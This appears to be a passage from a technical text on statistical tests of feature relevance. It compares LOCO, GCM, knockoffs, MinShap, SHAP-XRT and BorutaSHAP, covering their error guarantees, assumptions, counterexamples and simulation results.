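Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), introduced in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016), trains one model with all features and one without feature $j$ on half the data. It then measures how much larger the absolute error is without the feature on each case in the other half. The null hypothesis becomes that the mean or median of this excess error is at most zero. The test for the mean is valid in large samples, and a sign test for the median is valid at any sample size with almost no assumptions.

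This guarantee applies to the two fitted models, not to $\eta$. Du and colleagues show that if both models are perfect and we use squared error, LOCO measures the expected variance of $\eta(X)$ given the other features, which is zero exactly when the feature has zero weight. With imperfect models, LOCO can miss a feature that the models failed to use. The median is also a poor choice if $\eta$ depends on a feature for only a few cases, because the median excess error would be zero even with perfect models. The platelet count in the pneumonia data is probably such a feature.

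In a simulation with 200 cases and 500 features, five of which determined a numerical outcome, the lasso selected those five and 12 irrelevant ones. The LOCO intervals were well above zero for the five and close to zero for the 12.

The generalised covariance measure (GCM) of Shah and Peters uses two regressions. One predicts $X_j$ from the other features and the other predicts the label from them. For each case we multiply the two prediction errors, and the test statistic is

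$$T = \frac{\sqrt m \times \text{mean of the products}}{\text{standard deviation of the products}}.$$

If the feature has zero weight, $T$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. The main condition is that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/m$.

GCM can detect a feature only if its covariance with the label, given the other features, has a nonzero average. In XOR, with the label coded as 0 or 1, the covariance between $X_1$ and the label is 0.25 when $X_2 = 0$ and $-0.25$ when $X_2 = 1$. The average is zero, so GCM detects neither feature. Shah and Peters suggest also testing transformations of the features that the user chooses in advance. A suitable product of $X_1$ and $X_2$ would reveal the dependence, but only if the user thinks to include it.

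Knockoffs test the hypothesis of zero weight itself, but they need to know the distribution of the features. In the version by Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, we generate an artificial copy of every feature without looking at the labels. Swapping any features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. We then train a model on the originals and copies together and compute $W_j$, the importance of feature $j$ minus that of its copy. For a zero-weight feature, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative values indicates how many of the large positive ones are false. The procedure selects the features with $W_j \ge t$, where $t$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

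$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of zero-weight features among those selected, at or below $q$ for any sample size and any relationship between features and label. Almost any importance score works, including an aggregate SHAP value, as long as it treats originals and copies alike. With $q = 0.1$, however, the procedure selects either at least ten features or none, so it can never select any from a table with fewer than ten columns.

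Candès and colleagues also show why such a guarantee is valuable. When they simulated data with 500 cases and 200 features, the usual logistic regression test rejected a true null hypothesis in 17% to 19% of samples instead of the intended 5%.

### MinShap

MinShap, the method of Zheng and Raskutti, keeps the contributions in the Shapley formula but takes their minimum instead of their average:

$$\phi_j^{\min} = \min_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

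In a population game with a strictly proper loss, no contribution is negative. A zero-weight feature adds nothing to all the other features combined, so its minimum contribution is zero even if its Shapley value is large. In the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, the minimum contribution is 0 for the first two features and 1 for the third.

The converse needs a condition that Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity: if a feature adds nothing to a coalition $S$, it must also add nothing to any coalition $T$ that contains $S$. They prove that, under this condition, the minimum is zero if and only if the feature adds nothing to the set of all the others. If the minimum is zero, the feature adds nothing to some coalition, and therefore nothing to the largest one. Conversely, if it adds nothing to the largest one, the minimum is zero because that contribution is among those compared.

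When the condition holds and the distribution is known, we learn no more from checking whether the minimum is zero than from LOCO's single comparison. The argument for MinShap is that, in finite samples, a useless feature may improve one fitted model by chance but is less likely to improve every model in a long series.

### When the minimum misses a useful feature

When null monotonicity fails, MinShap can be wrong even with unlimited data. Neither coin in XOR adds anything by itself, so each has a minimum contribution of zero. The same is true of every suppressor.

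Zheng and Raskutti derive null monotonicity from two assumptions about the causal diagram. The first is faithfulness, which means that there are no independences beyond those the diagram implies. This assumption excludes XOR, and Ma and Tourani make it too. The second is that the label does not cause any feature.

The lemma that derives the condition is too strong as stated, because it covers all coalitions $S$ and $T$. A counterexample is the diagram

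$$X_j \to X_k \leftarrow X_l \to Y.$$

$X_j$ is independent of $Y$, so it adds nothing to the empty coalition. But once $X_k$ is known, $X_j$ gives information about $X_l$, which affects $Y$. For example, let $X_j$ and $X_l$ be independent with variance 1, let $X_k$ be their sum plus noise, and let $Y$ be $X_l$ plus noise. All variables are normal and both noise terms have variance 1. $X_k$ alone explains a variance of 1/3 in $Y$, while $X_k$ and $X_j$ together explain 1/2. $X_j$ therefore adds 0 to the empty coalition but 1/6 to $\{X_k\}$, which contradicts the lemma.

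The conclusion about the minimum still holds under the two assumptions. If an arrow runs from a feature directly to the label, faithfulness ensures that the two stay dependent given any set of other features. The feature therefore adds something to every coalition, and its minimum is positive. If there is no such arrow, the label's direct causes are all among the other features. Because the label has no effects that could supply further information, the feature adds nothing once those causes are known, so its minimum is zero. In the example, $X_j$ has zero weight, and its minimum is correctly zero.

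Zheng and Raskutti call the assumption about the label standard in machine learning because we treat the label as a function of the features. But in many classification problems, the label causes the features. In the blood test example, diabetes raises the glucose reading. MinShap would discard breakfast because its minimum is zero, even though the best classifier needs it. It would also discard feature 2, a suppressor in the simulation SD5, where each class generates its own feature values.

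A hidden cause can have the same effect even if the label causes nothing. In the earlier example with two sensors, if the label depended on the hidden signal, the sensor that records only the interference would have a minimum of zero, even though it improves the best prediction.

### The algorithm and its error guarantee

It would take too long to compute every contribution, so Zheng and Raskutti sample $K$ random orders of the features:

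1. Fit a model without features.
2. For each order, add the features one at a time and refit the model after each addition. Record how much the loss falls and estimate the standard error of that gain.
3. Take each feature's smallest gain over the $K$ orders.
4. Keep the feature if this gain is at least $\sqrt{-2\ln\alpha}$ times its standard error.

For $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 2.45 standard errors. The algorithm as printed does not separate training cases from test cases. We should measure the gains on held-out cases, because noise features tend to reduce the loss on training data.

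The theorem states that the probability of keeping a zero-weight feature is below $\alpha$ if $K$ is large enough, in proportion to the number of features with weight. The reason for this condition is that a proxy shows its redundancy only when it enters after the features that it stands in for. If there are $r$ of them, this happens in a random order with probability $1/(r+1)$. None of the $K$ orders has this property with probability

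$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{r+1}\Big)^K.$$

The proof leaves out this case. A complete bound on the Type I error would be $\alpha$ plus this probability. For a proxy that stands in for eight features, the extra term is 0.3% with 50 orders but 15% with 16. It falls below 5% at 26 orders. The problem affects only proxies, because pure noise does not depend on any particular order. A user who does not know $\eta$ also does not know $r$.

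Using more orders also makes the method less able to detect useful features. If the orders were independent and a useful feature passed the threshold in each with probability 0.99, it would pass in all 50 with probability 0.61. The loss is probably smaller in practice because the orders share the same data. Still, Zheng and Raskutti found that with 1,000 cases, using more orders led to more missed features.

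They therefore offer a less strict version that keeps a feature if there is evidence that it helps in at least $u$ of the $K$ orders. This weakens the protection against proxies. In Ma and Tourani's example, $Z$ summarises three features and has zero weight. It helps unless it enters after all three, so it helps in three quarters of the orders. With $u = 0.7K$, the lowest value in several of the experiments, a sensitive enough test would usually keep $Z$.

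### Simulations and real datasets

Zheng and Raskutti compared MinShap with LOCO, GCM and the lasso on four simulated outcomes, using 3,000 cases, 20 normally distributed features, 50 feature orders and gradient-boosted trees. MinShap and its variant Max-p, which converts the gains to p-values and uses the largest, had the highest accuracy. LOCO kept too many features, and GCM kept too few.

They also measured stability over 100 simulated datasets with the Jaccard index, the measure of overlap that Balfaqih and Arief applied to top-five lists. A value of 1 means every selection was the same.

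| Simulated outcome | MinShap | LOCO | GCM | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly linear, with two products | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Nonlinear | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Interactions that depend on a third feature | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Logistic function plus noise | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The lasso was the most stable method in the last three rows but selected the wrong features, so stability alone is weak evidence that a method selects the right ones. LOCO improved greatly when Zheng and Raskutti repeated it on random halves of the data and kept the features it selected at least 80% of the time. It then performed about as well as MinShap on three of the four outcomes, though it took much longer. This suggests that much of MinShap's advantage comes from repeated testing, which does not require taking a minimum over coalitions.

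All four outcomes are numbers, including the logistic one, so the comparison does not test the method on class labels. The designs also favour MinShap, because in at least three of them the zero-weight features appear to be independent of the useful ones, which makes them pure noise rather than proxies. The chains that Raskutti and colleagues simulated are a better test because they include proxies, and MinShap gave those proxies zero importance.

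The other favourable choice is to correlate the features that interact. In the third row, the outcome depends on products such as $X_1X_2$, and the two features in each product have a correlation of 0.5 or 0.9, so each feature helps to predict the outcome by itself. If the features were independent, none of the ten useful features would reduce the squared error alone, and all ten would have a minimum of zero.

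MinShap also lost its lead in harder conditions. When samples were small, LOCO and GCM had better F1 scores, which penalize both missed features and false selections. As the share of useful features grew, the scores of LOCO and GCM rose while MinShap's fell. The less strict version often did better in these conditions, but the researchers chose the value of $u$ with the highest F1 score, which requires already knowing which features are useful.

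On three real datasets, MinShap selected few features. The table compares it with GCM when both used random forests, and gives mean squared errors on held-out cases.

| Dataset | Features kept by MinShap | Error | Features kept by GCM | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine quality (1,599 wines) | 3 of 11 | 0.429 | 8 of 11 | 0.424 |
| California house values (20,640 districts) | 3 of 8 | 0.346 | 7 of 8 | 0.316 |
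| Diabetes progression (442 patients) | 2 of 10 | 3,708 | 6 of 10 | 3,294 |

MinShap is meant to find every feature that is not redundant, but Zheng and Raskutti emphasise that it reliably finds the most important ones, such as income and location for house prices. On the housing data, using only the features it selected raised the error by 9%, a difference about four times the standard error of either figure, so some of the features it dropped almost certainly carried signal. With boosted trees, it kept a fourth feature, average household size, and the gap almost disappeared (0.328 against 0.326).

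### SHAP-XRT

Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, keep the ordinary SHAP value and ask which hypotheses its terms can test. For a fixed model $f$, a case $x$ and a coalition $S$, their null hypothesis is that adding $x_j$ to the known values in $S$ does not change the distribution of the model's output, which is a hypothesis that does not involve the label.

To test it, we fix the features in $S$ and feature $j$ at their values in $x$, draw the remaining features from their distribution given those values, and record the output $t$. We then repeat this $K$ times with only $S$ fixed. The p-value is

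$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{outputs at least as large as } t\}}{K+1}.$$

If the null hypothesis is true, $\hat p$ falls below any level $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The test detects features that raise the output, and applying it to $1-f$ detects those that lower it.

The contribution $\gamma$ of feature $j$ to $S$, which is one term in its SHAP value, bounds the expected p-value. For large $K$, this expectation is at most $1-\gamma$, and if $\gamma$ is negative it is at least $\gamma^2$. The expected p-value is therefore below the 5% rejection threshold if $\gamma$ is above 0.95, and above the threshold if $\gamma$ is below $-0.22$. Most contributions in practice fall between these values, where the bounds do not determine whether to expect a rejection.

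Teneggi and colleagues also combine the tests for all coalitions into one test of whether the feature matters to any of them. They double the Shapley-weighted average of the p-values. The result has an expected value of at most $2(1-\phi_j)$, so at the 5% level, this bound guarantees an expected value of 0.05 or less only when the SHAP value is at least 0.975.

An experiment with blood smears shows how strict this is. A neural network detected malaria-infected cells, and the four quarters of each image served as features. In one image, two quarters contained infected cells, and each had a SHAP value of about 0.5. For one of these quarters, four of the eight individual tests rejected their null hypotheses, so the quarter clearly mattered to the model, but its SHAP value was too low to reject the combined hypothesis.

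Rejecting the combined hypothesis would not show that $\eta$ depends on a feature. In the earlier coin example, the model equals $\eta$ and ignores the proxy $X_2$. Learning that $X_2 = 1$ still raises the probability of an output of 0.9 from 0.5 to 0.8, so the null hypothesis is false for the empty coalition. $X_2$ would count as irrelevant only in the test that conditions on all the other features, and that result applies to $\eta$ only if the model has learned $\eta$.

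### BorutaSHAP and shuffled copies

BorutaSHAP, a software package that Eoghan Keany released in 2020, combines SHAP values with Boruta, an older feature selection method. It adds a shuffled copy of every column, called a shadow feature, to the table, trains a model on the originals and copies, and compares their aggregate SHAP values. The package repeats this with new shuffles and keeps the features that have higher values than the best shadow feature more often than expected by chance.

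Shuffling breaks a column's link to the label and to every other column, so a shadow feature is pure noise. Scoring higher than a shadow feature is evidence that a feature is not pure noise, but the feature could still be a proxy. In the forest of single-split trees from the section on noise columns, the proxy $X_2$ scored more than half as much as $X_1$. In a large sample, a shadow feature would score almost zero, so BorutaSHAP would keep both $X_1$ and $X_2$.

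A knockoff of $X_2$ behaves differently because it must have the same relationship to $X_1$ as $X_2$ does. Like $X_2$, it matches $X_1$ 80% of the time, so the model is equally likely to rely on either. As a result, $X_2$ scores higher than its knockoff only half the time.

Chance can still affect the comparison with noise after repeated shuffling. If a random column happens to match the labels well in one dataset, it keeps that advantage in every round, because only the shadow features (the shuffled copies) change. Requiring a feature to score higher than the best shadow feature reduces this risk, but it can also exclude weak features that carry signal. This is especially likely for features with few distinct values, because they are compared with shuffled copies of columns that offer a tree many more thresholds.

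### Cost, assumptions and power

The table compares the methods for 20 features. "Can exclude proxies" means the method can detect that a proxy has zero weight when its assumptions hold.

| Method | Model fits | Main assumption | What limits its power | Can exclude proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 21 | Both models are close to the best possible | Splits the data; misses what the models fail to learn | yes |
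| GCM | 40 | Both regressions are accurate | Misses effects that average out, as in XOR | yes |
| Knockoffs | 1, on 40 columns | The distribution of the features is known | Needs several selections; copies may closely resemble originals | yes |
| MinShap, 50 orders | about 1,000 | Faithfulness; the label causes no feature; no hidden causes that create suppressors | Misses suppressors; a feature must help in every order | yes |
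| SHAP-XRT | none, but 524,288 tests per feature and case | The distribution of missing features given known ones is available | Averages p-values over all coalitions | no |
| BorutaSHAP | 1 per round, on 40 columns | The model uses the signal in the features | A feature must beat the best shadow feature | no |

The error guarantees of LOCO, GCM, knockoffs and MinShap limit how often we keep a feature that fits the null hypothesis. None of them limits the opposite error, dropping a feature that $\eta$ depends on, which may matter more to someone who wants to discard features. A LOCO interval helps somewhat, because its upper end shows how much accuracy the fitted model might lose without the feature.

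As with exact duplicates, we cannot conclude from correct tests of individual features that several can be dropped at once. Candès and colleagues give an example in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, $X_3 = X_1 - X_2$, and the outcome depends on $X_1 + X_2$. Any two of the three features determine the third, so each has zero weight, but dropping all three removes the entire signal.
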